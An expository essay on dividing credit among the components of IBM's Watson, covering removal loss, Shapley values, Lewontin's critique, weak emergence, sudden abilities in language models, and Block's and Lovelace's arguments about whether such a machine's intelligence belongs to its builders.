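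### Three ways to measure a contribution

Write v(S) for the accuracy of a system that contains only the parts in the set S, and N for the set of all its parts. The simplest measure is the loss from removing one part while everything else stays in place:

removal loss of i = v(N) − v(N without i).

Statisticians call this leave-one-out, and IBM used it when it removed Watson's scorers one at a time. A second measure is the gain from adding the part to a bare system B:

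addition gain of i = v(B with i) − v(B).

*Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025) uses the term "keep-one-in" for comparing one part alone with no parts. IBM instead added components to a simple version of Watson, which Brown and colleagues call the Watson Answer Scoring Baseline.

The Shapley value takes an average over all the stages between a bare system and a full one. The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of players who cooperate. Imagine putting the n parts together one at a time, in every possible order, and noting how much the score rises when part i arrives. The Shapley value of i is the average of those rises:

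φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of parts in S. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the parts in S arrive before i. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the result as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". The removal loss and the gain over an empty system are two of the terms in this average, each with weight 1/n.

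### An invented quiz system

A hypothetical quiz system has a search program and two scorers, A and B. On 100 clues, search alone gets 50 right. Search with either scorer gets 60, and search with both gets 62. Without search, the system gets none right because the scorers have no candidate answers to score.

| Measure | Search | Scorer A | Scorer B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on removal from the full system | 62 | 2 | 2 | 66 |
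| Gain on addition to search alone | – | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Shapley value | 57.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 62 (before rounding) |

The removal losses add up to more than the system's whole score. For the two scorers alone, however, they add up to too little. Together the scorers add 12 points to a system that has search, but their removal losses total only 4 points, while their addition gains overstate the contribution at 20.

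The scores fit a system in which 50 clues need only search, 8 need search and either scorer, 2 need search and A, and 2 need search and B. Removing A from the full system therefore loses only the 2 clues that need A. Adding A to search alone gains those 2 and the 8 that B could also have handled.

The Shapley value splits each clue separately. Where a clue needs search and A, whichever arrives second completes the answer, so each gets half. Where a clue needs search and either scorer, A completes the answer in only one of the six possible orders (search, A, B), and B does so in one other. Search completes it in the remaining four. Search therefore gets two thirds of such a clue and each scorer gets a sixth:

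search: 50 + 8 × 2/3 + 4 × 1/2 = 57.3

A: 8 × 1/6 + 2 × 1/2 = 2.3.

Ferrucci and colleagues described this situation when they found that an algorithm's impact changed as the team added others. If the engineers install A first, they record a gain of 10 points for A and 2 for B. Installing B first reverses those figures, even though the code is identical. A history of a project's improvements therefore partly reflects the order in which people had their ideas.

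The example also shows why the features that best predicted right answers individually could make a poor set for Watson's merger. Suppose the team can use only two scorers and has a third candidate, C, which adds only 7 points to search, but on clues that neither A nor B can handle. Ranking by addition gain picks A and B, which score 62 together with search, while A and C would have scored 67. Ranking by removal loss fails when features duplicate each other. If two features are exact copies, each has a removal loss of zero however useful it is, so a team that removed every feature with zero loss would remove both.

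### The rules behind the Shapley value

Shapley derived his formula from a few rules, or axioms, that he thought a fair division should obey:

- The shares add up to the score of the whole system.
- Two parts that add the same amount to every combination of the others get equal shares.
- A part that never changes the score gets nothing.
- If a score is the sum of two other scores, each part's share of it is the sum of its shares of those two.

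Only one formula satisfies all the rules (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Shapley value*). The proof assumes that the rules hold for every conceivable game, but Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that they still pick out a single answer when they apply only to one given game and the smaller games inside it. This largely answers the objection that an engineer cares about only one system.

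The last rule, additivity, matters more than it seems to. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point out that game theorists have called it mathematically convenient and less innocent than the others. Without it, one could split the total equally among all the parts that ever make a difference. Search, A and B would then get 20.7 points each, which would satisfy the other three rules.

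For a quiz system, additivity seems fairly harmless. The number of right answers on a test is the sum of the right answers on its history clues and on all its other clues, so it would be odd if a scorer's credit didn't add up in the same way. The clue-by-clue calculation above relied on this. The rule that the shares must add up to the total is more open to doubt. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) ask in *Feature Importance* why anyone should expect importance to be additive when the parts interact.

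### Bricks and mortar

The geneticist Richard Lewontin argued in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted in 2006) that in such cases there is nothing to divide. If two men lay bricks for a wall, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each laid. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, Lewontin thought it absurd to compare their contributions by measuring the volumes of mortar and brick. In his view, it makes no more sense to say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes and how many from his environment.

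Geneticists had a substitute, which was to divide up the differences between individuals. The analysis of variance writes a person's deviation from the average height μ as

Y − μ = (G − μ) + (E − μ) + GE + e,

where Y is the person's height, G is the average height of people with the same genes, E is the average height of people in the same environment, GE is the interaction between the two, and e is whatever is left over. Lewontin objected that this answers a different question, and that the answer holds only for the population someone happened to measure. A gene can matter a great deal and still explain none of the variation, because everybody in the population has the same version of it. A trait can also be completely heritable in a population and yet change when the environment does.

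If a team compares many versions of Watson that all contain search, search explains none of the differences in their scores, even though every version would score zero without it. Likewise, the value of Watson's geography scorer depended on how many geography clues were in the test.

The philosopher Elliott Sober refined the argument in "Apportioning Causal Responsibility" (1988). When gravity and an electrical force both act on a particle, a physicist can say how much each contributes to its acceleration, because each force has its own effect whether or not the other is there. Sober argued that the absence of interaction, in the statistician's sense, isn't enough for causes to be treated like this, although Lewontin's discussion might suggest that it is.

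Suppose fertiliser adds 10 centimetres to either of two varieties of maize, and one variety grows 20 centimetres taller than the other with or without fertiliser. Variety then accounts for 20 of the 30 centimetres between the shortest plants and the tallest. But we can't say that genes produced two thirds of any plant's height, because a plant with no genes wouldn't have grown at all. Similarly, if scorers A and B each added 10 points whether or not the other was present, we could credit each with 10 points of the improvement over search alone, but we still wouldn't know how to divide the whole score between search and the scorers.

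Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, reports that Lewontin's conclusion about single cases is now widely accepted.

Shapley values do give a unique answer, even for the wall. Because there is no wall unless both men work, each man completes it in half of the possible orders and gets half the credit. But the split is the same whether the mortar took ten minutes or ten days. More generally, Kumar and colleagues state that whenever the value is zero unless all the parts are present, the Shapley value divides it equally.

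Watson's search and its later stages come close to this, since neither achieves much without the other. The search succeeded for about 87 percent of clues, and the later stages for about 82 percent of those. If we count each as achieving nothing alone, the Shapley value gives them equal shares of the 71.3 percent accuracy, or about 35.7 points each. If the search had succeeded for 99 percent of clues and the later stages for only 72 percent of those, the accuracy and the shares would have been almost the same. The Shapley value correctly reflects that both were necessary, but it doesn't show which did its job better.

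So the uniqueness proof doesn't refute Lewontin. It shows that there is only one division once people have chosen the rules, the parts and the meaning of "absent", and Lewontin claimed that nothing in the causes themselves determines those choices.

### Where one part ends and another begins

If the engineers pack scorers A and B into a single module, the system's answers don't change, but the scorers' joint credit rises from 4.7 points to 6. Each of the 12 clues that need a scorer now has just two necessary parts, search and the module, so the module gets half the credit for each. Before the merger, the two scorers together got only a third of the credit for each of the 8 clues that either could handle. *The Shapley group value* (2014) defines a group's worth this way, treating its members as one player.

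Splitting a part has the opposite effect on the credit the others get. If the team again leaves the code unchanged but counts search as two parts, one that writes queries and one that runs them, and neither works without the other, each scorer's credit falls from 2.3 points to 1.3. The two halves of search then get 59.3 points between them, 2 more than search got as a single part.

Copies cause a similar problem. With only search and A in the system, A's Shapley value is 5. Adding a second copy of A can't improve any answer, but the two copies then get 1.7 points each, or 3.3 together, and search gains the difference. Kumar and colleagues prove a version of this for statistical models. In their example, a model uses a sensitive trait, such as a person's race, and a seemingly harmless trait that always matches it. Two fairness audits of that model would give different figures if one counted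 the traits as a single input and the other counted them as two.

Some statisticians recommend Shapley values because they give some credit to every member of a redundant group, whereas removing members one at a time gives them none. Verdinelli and Wasserman agree that Shapley values do this but doubt that it solves the problem. If a useful feature has many exact copies, its Shapley value is the original credit divided by the number of copies. That may be close to zero, so a reader could still conclude that the feature hardly matters.

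Watson had no natural list of parts for dividing the credit, since its builders could have divided it among individual scorers, groups of scorers or software projects.

### What remains when a part is absent

The example so far has treated search as a part that can be missing. An engineer might reasonably object that nobody would build a quiz system without it. If search is always present and only the scorers can be removed, the total to divide is the 12 points the scorers add. A and B then get 6 points each, more than twice their earlier share.

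The choice makes the same difference with IBM's real figures. Watson lost 21.1 points without its scorers. If we treat the rest of Watson as always present, the scorers together get credit for all 21.1 points. If we treat the rest as a second part that could also be missing, they get credit for half, or about 10.6.

The lower figure results from including useless systems in the average. A is added before search in half of all orders and gets zero each time. Verdinelli and Wasserman ask why we should care how a measure behaves on such poor versions of a model. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) likewise attributes misleading Shapley values partly to combinations that should never have counted. One proposed remedy averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. With search always first, A and B again get 6 points each.

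Kumar and colleagues object that the answer then depends on how much somebody already knows about the causes. This is a serious problem for a model of people's incomes, for example, but a much smaller one for Watson, because its engineers decided which stage fed into which.

Most published criticism of Shapley values concerns a different use, explaining a trained model's output by dividing it among the model's inputs. A model can't run with an input missing, so researchers imitate its absence in one of two ways. The interventional method replaces the input with values drawn at random, regardless of the other inputs. The conditional method averages over the values that usually occur with the inputs still present.

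The interventional and conditional methods can differ on whether a feature gets any credit at all. If Watson's final merger gave a feature a weight of zero, changing that feature would never change the confidence, so the interventional method would give it no credit. But if the feature usually agreed with another one that the merger did use, the conditional method would give it credit, because someone who knew its value could guess the confidence better.

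The interventional method also has a drawback, since it feeds the model combinations of inputs that never occur. Watson's merger could receive both a date score and a flag marking that score as missing. Shuffling only one of them would produce candidates that had a valid date score but were flagged as missing one, and the merger had not been trained on such candidates.

IBM avoided this by retraining the merger after each removal. But retraining produces a slightly different system, so its accuracy shows how much a scorer contributed when everything else could adjust to its removal. It doesn't show how much the finished Watson relied on that scorer to answer a particular clue.

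*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) makes a harsher criticism. It calls an input relevant if at least one explanation with no unnecessary conditions uses it to explain the output. It proves that, for functions with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, an irrelevant input can get a higher Shapley value than a relevant one. In such cases, the values would mislead people about what caused a prediction.

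Later work mostly defends the mathematics by claiming less for it. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) explains that an input the function ignores can still affect the score in the game researchers build from that function, so the rule that useless players get no credit doesn't ensure that the input gets none. It suggests treating such rules as descriptions of what a method guarantees, not as tests every good method must pass. *Null importance* (2026) adds that even a share of zero can't be interpreted without knowing which score was divided. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) asks researchers to state which of the several "Shapley values" they have computed. This advice is sensible, but it concedes most of what the critics wanted.

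Watson's components are an easier case than a model's inputs, because an engineer can remove a scorer and run the system without it. But testing every combination of fifty scorers would take 2⁵⁰ runs, or about a quadrillion. Ferrucci and colleagues ran more than 5,500 experiments in three years, each averaging about 2,000 hours of processor time. Biologists who disable genes to find out what they do have the same difficulty, and *Can single knockouts accurately single out gene functions?* describes a way to estimate Shapley values from a small part of the full set of experiments. Testing Watson's scorers in one random order would take about 50 runs, so IBM's experiments could have covered roughly 110 orders.

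### Choosing a measure

Many practical decisions don't need a division of credit at all.

| Decision | What to measure | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Which part to cut | The loss from removing it from the full system | 2 points for A or B |
| Whether to cut several parts | The loss from removing them together | 12 points for A and B |
| Which scorer to put in a small new system | The gain over search alone | 10 points for A or B |
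| Whether to keep a newly built scorer | The gain over the current full system | It has to beat 62 |
| How to split a fixed reward | The Shapley value, for an agreed list of parts | 57.3, 2.3 and 2.3 |

When deciding which components to cut, the removal loss has the advantage of being easy to interpret. Verdinelli and Wasserman question what a Shapley value of 7.2 would tell anyone, and recommend a slightly modified leave-one-out measure. The removal loss has to be measured again after every cut, because once A is gone, removing B lowers the score by 10 points instead of 2.

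None of the three measures shows which existing part most needs work. Search has by far the largest share of the credit in the example, and it would in Watson too if the scorers were counted one by one. Yet perfect later stages would have raised Watson's accuracy by about 16 points, and a perfect search by only about 11. Kumar and colleagues show that an input can have a high Shapley value even when changing it cannot improve the result. In their model, the output is 2 − (x − 1)², where x averages 0 and has a variance of 1. A person with x = 1 gets the highest possible output, 2, while the average output is 0, so the input's Shapley value is +2. The person might take this as a reason to raise x further, but any change would lower the output. IBM's estimates of how much accuracy would rise if a problem were solved completely were a better guide to what to build next.

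The Shapley value suits cases where people must divide a fixed sum and have no reason to favour one order of arrival over another. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* proposes it for lawsuits in which several wrongdoers have caused one loss. A company could use it to split a bonus among the teams behind a system like Watson, but it would have to settle the list of parts before announcing the method. Otherwise, in the example, the search team could raise its share by 2 points by registering its program as two components, and the scorer teams could gain 1.3 points by merging theirs.

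## Could the whole system's performance be predicted from its parts?

IBM could predict Watson's performance from its parts only roughly. The team could estimate the most that solving a problem might gain, but to find out what a new component did for accuracy, they had to put it into the full system and run thousands of clues. People often call performance of this kind "emergent". The word can express at least three different claims:

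- The whole does something that none of its parts does.
- Nobody can compute the whole's performance from separate measurements of the parts.
- Nobody can find out the performance without running the system.

A simple circuit shows why these need separating. The philosopher William Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, discusses the electronic oscillator, which an engineer can make by connecting a coil, a capacitor and a resistor to a voltage source. None of these parts oscillates by itself. Yet the engineer can calculate the circuit's frequency from measurements of the separate parts. If the resistance is small, the frequency is

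f = 1 / (2π√(LC)),

where L is the inductance of the coil and C is the capacitance of the capacitor. A coil of 1 millihenry and a capacitor of 1 microfarad give about 5,000 cycles per second, and nobody has to build the circuit to find this out.

Watson also did something that none of its parts could do. The oscillator shows that such a system can still be completely predictable from its parts, so this can't explain why IBM needed so many experiments.

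### When a whole is just the sum of its parts

Wimsatt (1997), in *Aggregativity*, notes that most scientists call a system property emergent if it depends on how the parts are organised. He defines the opposite, a mere aggregate, by four conditions. The number of lines of code in Watson meets all four, but Watson's accuracy does not.

| Condition for a mere aggregate | Lines of code | Accuracy |
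|---|---|---|
| Rearranging the parts changes nothing | Met | Fails, because scorers need candidates from the search |
| Adding or removing parts changes only the amount | Met | Roughly met for scorers, but without search there are no answers |
| Splitting the system into groups and recombining them changes nothing | Met | Fails, because two mergers with 25 scorers each need not do as well as one with 50 |
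| The parts don't help or hinder one another | Met | Fails, because scorers overlap |

Very few properties pass this test. Mass does, for ordinary purposes, but even volume doesn't, since salt dissolved in water takes up less room than the salt and the water did separately. It is therefore not unusual that Watson's accuracy fails the test.

A property can also look like an aggregate until someone changes the conditions. Wimsatt's example is a chain of amplifiers that multiply a signal by A₁, A₂, A₃ and A₄. The total amplification should be A₁ × A₂ × A₃ × A₄ in any order, but real amplifiers distort signals that are too weak or too strong for them, so their order matters.

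Watson's accuracy has a similar formula, r × s, where r is the success rate of the search and s is that of the later stages. If s stayed the same whenever r changed, IBM could have predicted the effect of a better search by multiplying the new r by the old s. For the enlarged corpus, this would have given an accuracy of about 67 percent, which accounts for about two thirds of the actual gain. The measured accuracy was higher, at 70.4 percent, because the new texts helped the scorers as well as the search.

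Wimsatt uses the biologist Richard Levins's distinction between composed and evolved systems. In a composed system, such as an engineer's circuit, one can learn everything about each part by studying it in isolation. In an evolved system, the parts have developed together, and it may be hard even to identify them. Watson's scorers fit the description of a composed system fairly well, but the final merger's weights are closer to an evolved system because they depend on all the scorers together.

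### Weak emergence

In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau gives a precise version of the claim that one has to run a system to know what it will do. He considers a system of small parts, with a rule for how the parts change from one moment to the next and outside conditions that affect them. A property of the whole is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule and the conditions, but only by simulation, applying the rule step by step.

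His main example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. Some patterns are easy to predict, such as a square of four living cells, which never changes. But a five-cell pattern called the R pentomino grows and scatters smaller patterns across the grid. The only known way to tell whether it will grow forever is to run it, and it turns out to settle down after 1,103 steps.

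Watson's programs and trained weights are the rule, and a clue is an outside condition. Together they determine whether Watson gets the clue right. Some results can be predicted without simulation. For example, anyone who understands the design can see that Watson would answer nothing correctly without its search stage. For most clues, though, there is no known way to predict the result without simulating the system.

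Proving that no shortcut exists is hard. Bedau has no such proof for the R pentomino, but argues that experience can still support the claim. That seems reasonable for Watson too, because in years of work its engineers found no quicker way to predict its performance than running it.

However, Bedau calls weak emergence "the rule rather than the exception" in complex systems, and accepts that even a knife's ability to slice bread might qualify, given how many molecules are involved. Watson's accuracy can therefore be weakly emergent without Watson having anything special in common with a mind.

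### What IBM learned only by running Watson

According to Brown and colleagues, a developer with a new component first checked that it did its own job properly, and then measured its effect on the full system. If it helped, the developer registered it for the next "weekly run". One person then assembled the new versions of all the components into a single system, retrained the final merger and ran the test sets. If the run succeeded, the new system became the baseline for further work.

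These runs were weekly at first, then every two or three weeks as Watson grew, and eventually only when enough had changed. A full run used more than 14,000 training questions and could produce over 750 gigabytes of output. Including smaller tests, the team ran more than 7,000 experiments in about four years, or nearly five a day.

The engineers tested so much partly because they needed precise results, so the amount of testing doesn't by itself show that they couldn't calculate those results. They were deciding whether to keep components that might add half a percentage point. A forecast that was off by two points would have been too imprecise for that decision, though quite good for most purposes.

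Published results from other systems were not much help in predicting performance. Ferrucci and colleagues found it difficult to move a published method from its original system to a different one and get comparable results. A method's published score depended partly on the system around it.

#### Ramadan

A hand-written rule could also have effects the team hadn't foreseen. *Watson's Lead Developer* (Gianchandani, 2011) recounts a story that Ferrucci told at a conference. Watson kept giving answers that weren't months in the category "Months of the Year", so Ferrucci had the team add a filter that accepted only January to December when a clue asked for a month. Watson then got a clue about the ninth month of the Muslim calendar, and the filter ruled out the correct answer, "Ramadan".

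This error involved no complicated interaction, though people often have such errors in mind when they call a complex system unpredictable. The team had failed to foresee the clue, and a single program with the same rule would have made the same mistake. Anyone who had thought of Ramadan could have seen, without running anything, that the rule would exclude it, so the failure isn't weakly emergent by Bedau's definition.

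The experience helps explain why Watson ended up with no absolute filters. Other evidence can outweigh a score against an unlikely type of answer, but it can't bring back an answer that a filter has removed.

#### Toronto

Watson's best-known mistake came at the end of the first televised game. The Final Jeopardy category was "U.S. Cities", and the clue asked for a city whose largest airport is named for a World War II hero and whose second largest is named for a World War II battle. Jennings and Rutter both answered Chicago, but Watson answered Toronto.

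Good Morning America reported that IBM's developers were puzzled. Ferrucci then offered several reasons, which eWeek summarised. Category titles on *Jeopardy!* only weakly suggest the type of answer, so Watson gave them little weight. It would have given American cities more weight if the clue had contained the words "U.S. city". The United States also has several places called Toronto, and the Canadian city has an American League baseball team. These reasons are plausible, but Ferrucci gave them after he knew the result, and much the same facts would have been available if Watson had answered Chicago.

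According to Gianchandani, Watson's confidence was 14 percent for Toronto, 11 percent for Chicago and 10 percent for Omaha. Toronto's odds were therefore 14 to 86, or 0.163, and Chicago's were 11 to 89, or 0.124. Evidence that raised Chicago's odds by about a third would have put it level with Toronto. When the leading candidates are this close, a small change in one score can change the answer, so it is not surprising that people who knew the system well couldn't foresee which city would win.

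They could have foreseen that the answer would probably be wrong, though the particular mistake was hard to predict. Watson had calculated a confidence of 14 percent, and if its confidence scores were accurate, such an answer would be wrong about six times in seven. On an ordinary clue Watson would not have buzzed in, but every contestant has to answer in Final Jeopardy.

### What IBM could forecast

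Before working on a problem, the team made what Brown and colleagues call a headroom estimate, the gain in accuracy if somebody solved the problem completely. For a class of clues, this is

headroom = share of clues in the class × share of those that Watson gets wrong.

The Constrainer, which checked spelling and similar constraints, improved Watson's performance by much less than the estimated headroom. Watson detected constraints in 561 of 3,571 test clues. Without the Constrainer, it got 36.4 percent of those wrong, so the headroom was 561/3,571 × 36.4, or 5.7 points. Adding the Constrainer gained 1.8 points, a little under a third of that.

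From the estimate, the team could have concluded that constraints were worth working on and that no solution could add ten points, but not whether to expect a gain of one point or five. The estimate is a firm limit only if the new component doesn't change the answers to other clues. Retraining the final merger can change those answers, for better or worse.

Some calculations came closer. For database lookups, multiplying the success rates of the separate steps gave nearly the measured result. This calculation is easy because the steps run in sequence and nothing else can make up for a failed step, whereas most of Watson had many methods working side by side.

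Watson's overall progress was fairly regular too. *Empirical methods in an open domain question answering system* (Gallagher, 2015) reports that the first DeepQA system got about 30 percent of clues right in December 2007, and that the figure was 68 percent by April 2010. Ferrucci and colleagues described the progress as "incremental but steady" after some early jumps. Progress was slowing by 2010 because the remaining problems were either very hard or affected few clues.

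Steady progress can come from unpredictable experiments, so IBM's steady progress does not show that the effects of individual components were predictable. Suppose that one new component in five adds half a point, the rest add nothing, and nobody can tell in advance which will work. A team that tries 50 components and keeps the successful ones will gain 5 points on average, and about two thirds of the time it will gain between about 3.5 and 6.5. The team could forecast its total gain quite well even if it couldn't forecast any single result. IBM's team also kept components after seeing whether they helped, so its baseline was bound to rise more smoothly than its experimental results.

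### Knowing how Watson works without knowing why

Zadrozny and colleagues complained in 2015 that IBM's papers and patents explain how Watson works, but not why. They wanted a theory that would identify the essential features of the design. For example, Watson checked whether a candidate answer was the right type of thing only after generating it, and they asked whether this was a fundamental idea or "a piece of lucky heuristics". They knew of no theory for deciding how many scorers to use or how different the scorers should be. They also knew of no other system that had equalled Watson's accuracy in the four years since the match.

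A theory like that would have let IBM replace some experiments with calculations. Without one, it is hard to say how Watson would do on a new kind of question, or whether half the scorers would have been enough. The complaint doesn't imply that IBM's description of the parts was incomplete. They proposed an open online collaboration to work out the theory, modelled on projects in which mathematicians solve problems together.

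Zadrozny also supervised an attempt to rebuild the system. Gallagher and 16 other contributors at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte spent two years on Watsonsim, an open-source program with the same general design. In more than 5,600 experiments, it answered at most 41 percent of *Jeopardy!* clues correctly, compared with Watson's 71 percent. Another open-source system, YodaQA, answered 32.6 percent of TREC questions correctly, but these questions aren't directly comparable to *Jeopardy!* clues.

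Watsonsim may have scored lower than Watson because it had far fewer components and students wrote most of it. Its 41 percent lies between DeepQA's first results and its later ones, about where one might expect a partly built version to be. These explanations are simpler than supposing that IBM's published description leaves out something vital. The lower score does show that copying the overall design isn't enough to match Watson's performance.

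Accuracy fell when the Watsonsim team suggested extra candidates using Wikipedia's list of alternative names that lead to each article. The names seemed a good source of synonyms, but they brought in too many wrong candidates. Gallagher also tested 14,400 combinations of settings for one of the learning methods and found 463 separate peaks in accuracy, only two of which reached the maximum. No simple rule would have led to the best settings. But the test used only 10,000 candidate answers, about as many as 100 questions produce, so some of the peaks may have been due to chance.

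Gallagher then trained the ranking model on one feature at a time. No single feature made the model more accurate than a program that marked every candidate as incorrect. The model was noticeably more accurate with all the features together, and removing one of them often made almost no difference.

The first of these results is only weak evidence that the features were useless except in combination, because the test couldn't detect the information in a single weak feature. Nearly all candidates are wrong, so a model with only one useful but weak feature would still call every candidate wrong and score exactly the same as the program that ignores the evidence.

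### Unpredictable abilities can still have a basis in the parts

Suppose two scorers each favour the right answer on 60 of 100 clues. We can't work out from these totals alone how often at least one scorer is right. It could be on only 60 clues, if both succeed on the same ones, or on all 100. But if the developers test each scorer separately and keep a list of the clues it got right, anyone can find the number by comparing the lists.

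The same applies to Watson on a larger scale. Its scorers didn't exchange information, so IBM could have run each one alone on the same candidates and passages and saved its scores. The final merger would have produced the same answers from those saved scores as it did when the scorers ran together. The merger's formulas and the separate outputs of the other components are therefore enough to determine Watson's accuracy. A short summary of each component, such as its average gain in some other system, would not have been enough to predict it.

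The team used this when looking for the causes of errors. Brown and colleagues give the example of a clue whose right answer, "Sam", ranked 32nd in one version of Watson and first in another. Their analysis tool listed the answer's scores in both versions and highlighted those that differed, so the developers could see which part of the system had caused the change, even if they might never have predicted it.

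So an ability that nobody could have predicted may still come from the parts, because unpredictability only limits what people can know in advance. Bedau's account of weak emergence leads to the same conclusion, even though philosophers disagree about how to interpret it. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* discusses the objection that weak emergence is only a matter of what we can know. Bedau denies this, arguing that even a vastly faster calculator would have to simulate the system. If the critics are right, weak emergence describes our knowledge and has no bearing on where an ability comes from. On Bedau's view, a weakly emergent property follows by definition from the parts and their rule.

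Some philosophers have defended a stronger view, that a whole has causal powers that don't come from the powers of its parts. Bedau finds such powers "uncomfortably like magic" and sees little sign that any science needs them. Explaining Watson doesn't require them either, since its programs account for every score.

Watson's components can together fully explain its answer to a clue, even if no single component is responsible for it. Similarly, the oscillator's frequency depends on the coil, the capacitor and the connection between them.

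### Sudden abilities in language models

Researchers have had a similar argument about language models. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't (quoted in *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models*, 2026). They added that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until they reached a certain size, and then improved quickly. Many people took this as evidence that forecasting was impossible, according to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026).

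Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose an answer has ten words or symbols, the model gets each one right with probability p, and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. If errors are independent, the expected score is p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each symbol right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
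| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model that improves steadily from 50 to 70 percent seems to have learned nothing, while one that improves from 80 to 95 percent seems to have made a leap. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a simpler case, in which a hidden score rises gradually with a model's size but the test shows only whether that score has passed a fixed mark.

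Watson's accuracy is also a measure of this kind. It gives credit only when the right answer ranks first, so ranking Chicago second earned Watson no more credit than ranking it last would have. A new scorer could move right answers closer to the top on hundreds of clues without raising accuracy. If the next scorer then moved those answers into first place, it might appear to have produced the entire gain.

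By late 2026, the evidence supported neither side completely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that the choice of measure explains some of the reported jumps but not all. It cites several studies from 2024 to 2026 that found sharp changes even with continuous measures. Averages, on the other hand, have turned out to be fairly predictable. *Forecasting Downstream Performance* describes a comparison of 31 models on 12 tests, in which how well a model predicted text was closely related to its test scores, with a correlation of about −0.95. (The correlation is negative because the measure of text prediction counts errors, so lower is better.)

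*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports abilities that appeared suddenly even when the researchers measured the probability of the correct next piece of text, which can change smoothly. The timing was partly random: models of the same size that started from different random numbers acquired an ability at different points or not at all, so nobody could have predicted exactly when a given model would acquire it. Yet the ability depended on a few parts that the researchers could identify. These were attention heads, small components that carry information from one part of a text to another. By replacing the activity of a handful of them, the researchers could bring out an ability before the model had acquired it in training.

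## Did Watson itself have any intelligence, or did its builders?

Someone could accept every result of IBM's component experiments and still deny that Watson itself had any intelligence. They might credit the intelligence behind its answers to the people who built it, or they might argue that it answered clues without any intelligence. The project's history gives the first view real support, but the builders' ability was different from the one that won the match. The second view depends mostly on what understanding is, which experiments on Watson can't settle.

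### A machine that repeats its programmers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds an hour of sensible conversation by looking up every reply. Someone types a sentence, A. The machine searches an enormous list of conversations for those that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the person answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. Its programmers have written out in advance every conversation that fits into an hour and in which the machine's replies make sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might imagine what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

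This machine would pass an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. But Block said it had "the intelligence of a toaster" and credited its programmers with all the intelligence in its replies. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He concluded that behaviour alone can't show whether a system is intelligent, because how the system produces the behaviour also matters.

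Nobody could build such a machine. Block cites an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. There would then be (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations of 100 sentences, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied that he was attacking a definition of intelligence, so the machine only had to be conceivable. A later paper, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its verbal behaviour shows this, not its inner processes.

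### How far Watson resembles it

IBM could have built a small version of Block's machine for *Jeopardy!* by storing the about 200,000 available past clues with their answers and looking up each new clue among them. If there are 10¹⁵ possible one-sentence clues, this list would have covered one in five billion. Watson answered 71 percent of clues that neither its programs nor its developers had seen before. It used old clues to set the weights in the final merger, so for a typical new clue nobody at IBM had thought of the answer in advance.

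Often, someone outside IBM already knew the answer and had written it down. Whoever wrote that Ford pardoned Nixon on September 8, 1974 knew who received the pardon, and Watson only had to find the sentence and choose the right man. Block gave the example of a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. His brilliant play in both games is no evidence that he is clever. Block thought a performance misleads us about a system's intelligence to the degree that it echoes someone else's.

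Some of Watson's answers echoed people more closely than others. The Nixon answer was a very close echo. To recognise Tourette syndrome from its symptoms, Watson used sentences from several websites, and none of their writers needed to have the whole clue in mind. When Watson solved an anagram, its answer echoed nobody, although a person had written the rule for rearranging the letters.

Block wrote that if engineers gave a machine general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, the machine's intelligence would be its own rather than theirs, just as a person's intelligence doesn't belong to the parents who did so much to produce it.

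Watson partly meets this condition. In PBS's *Smartest Machine* (2011), a set of replies to viewers' questions, Ferrucci explained that Watson had derived some generalisations, such as "inventors patent inventions", from large amounts of text. For more complex relations, it relied on concepts and rules that people had encoded. The final merger also learned how much weight to give each kind of evidence, but people had decided which kinds to collect.

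We can't tell from Block's argument whether this is enough learning. He admitted that he couldn't say exactly what "richness" of processing his own machine lacked. Watson was clearly more than a list of stored replies, but we can't use his example to measure how much more.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

An older argument would credit the programmers no matter how much a machine learns. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it could not originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

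The mathematician Alan Turing replied in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950) that machines often surprised him, usually because he had not worked out everything his instructions implied. He thought people overlook such surprises because they assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. He also asked how anyone could be certain that their original work was not just the growth of a seed planted by a teacher.

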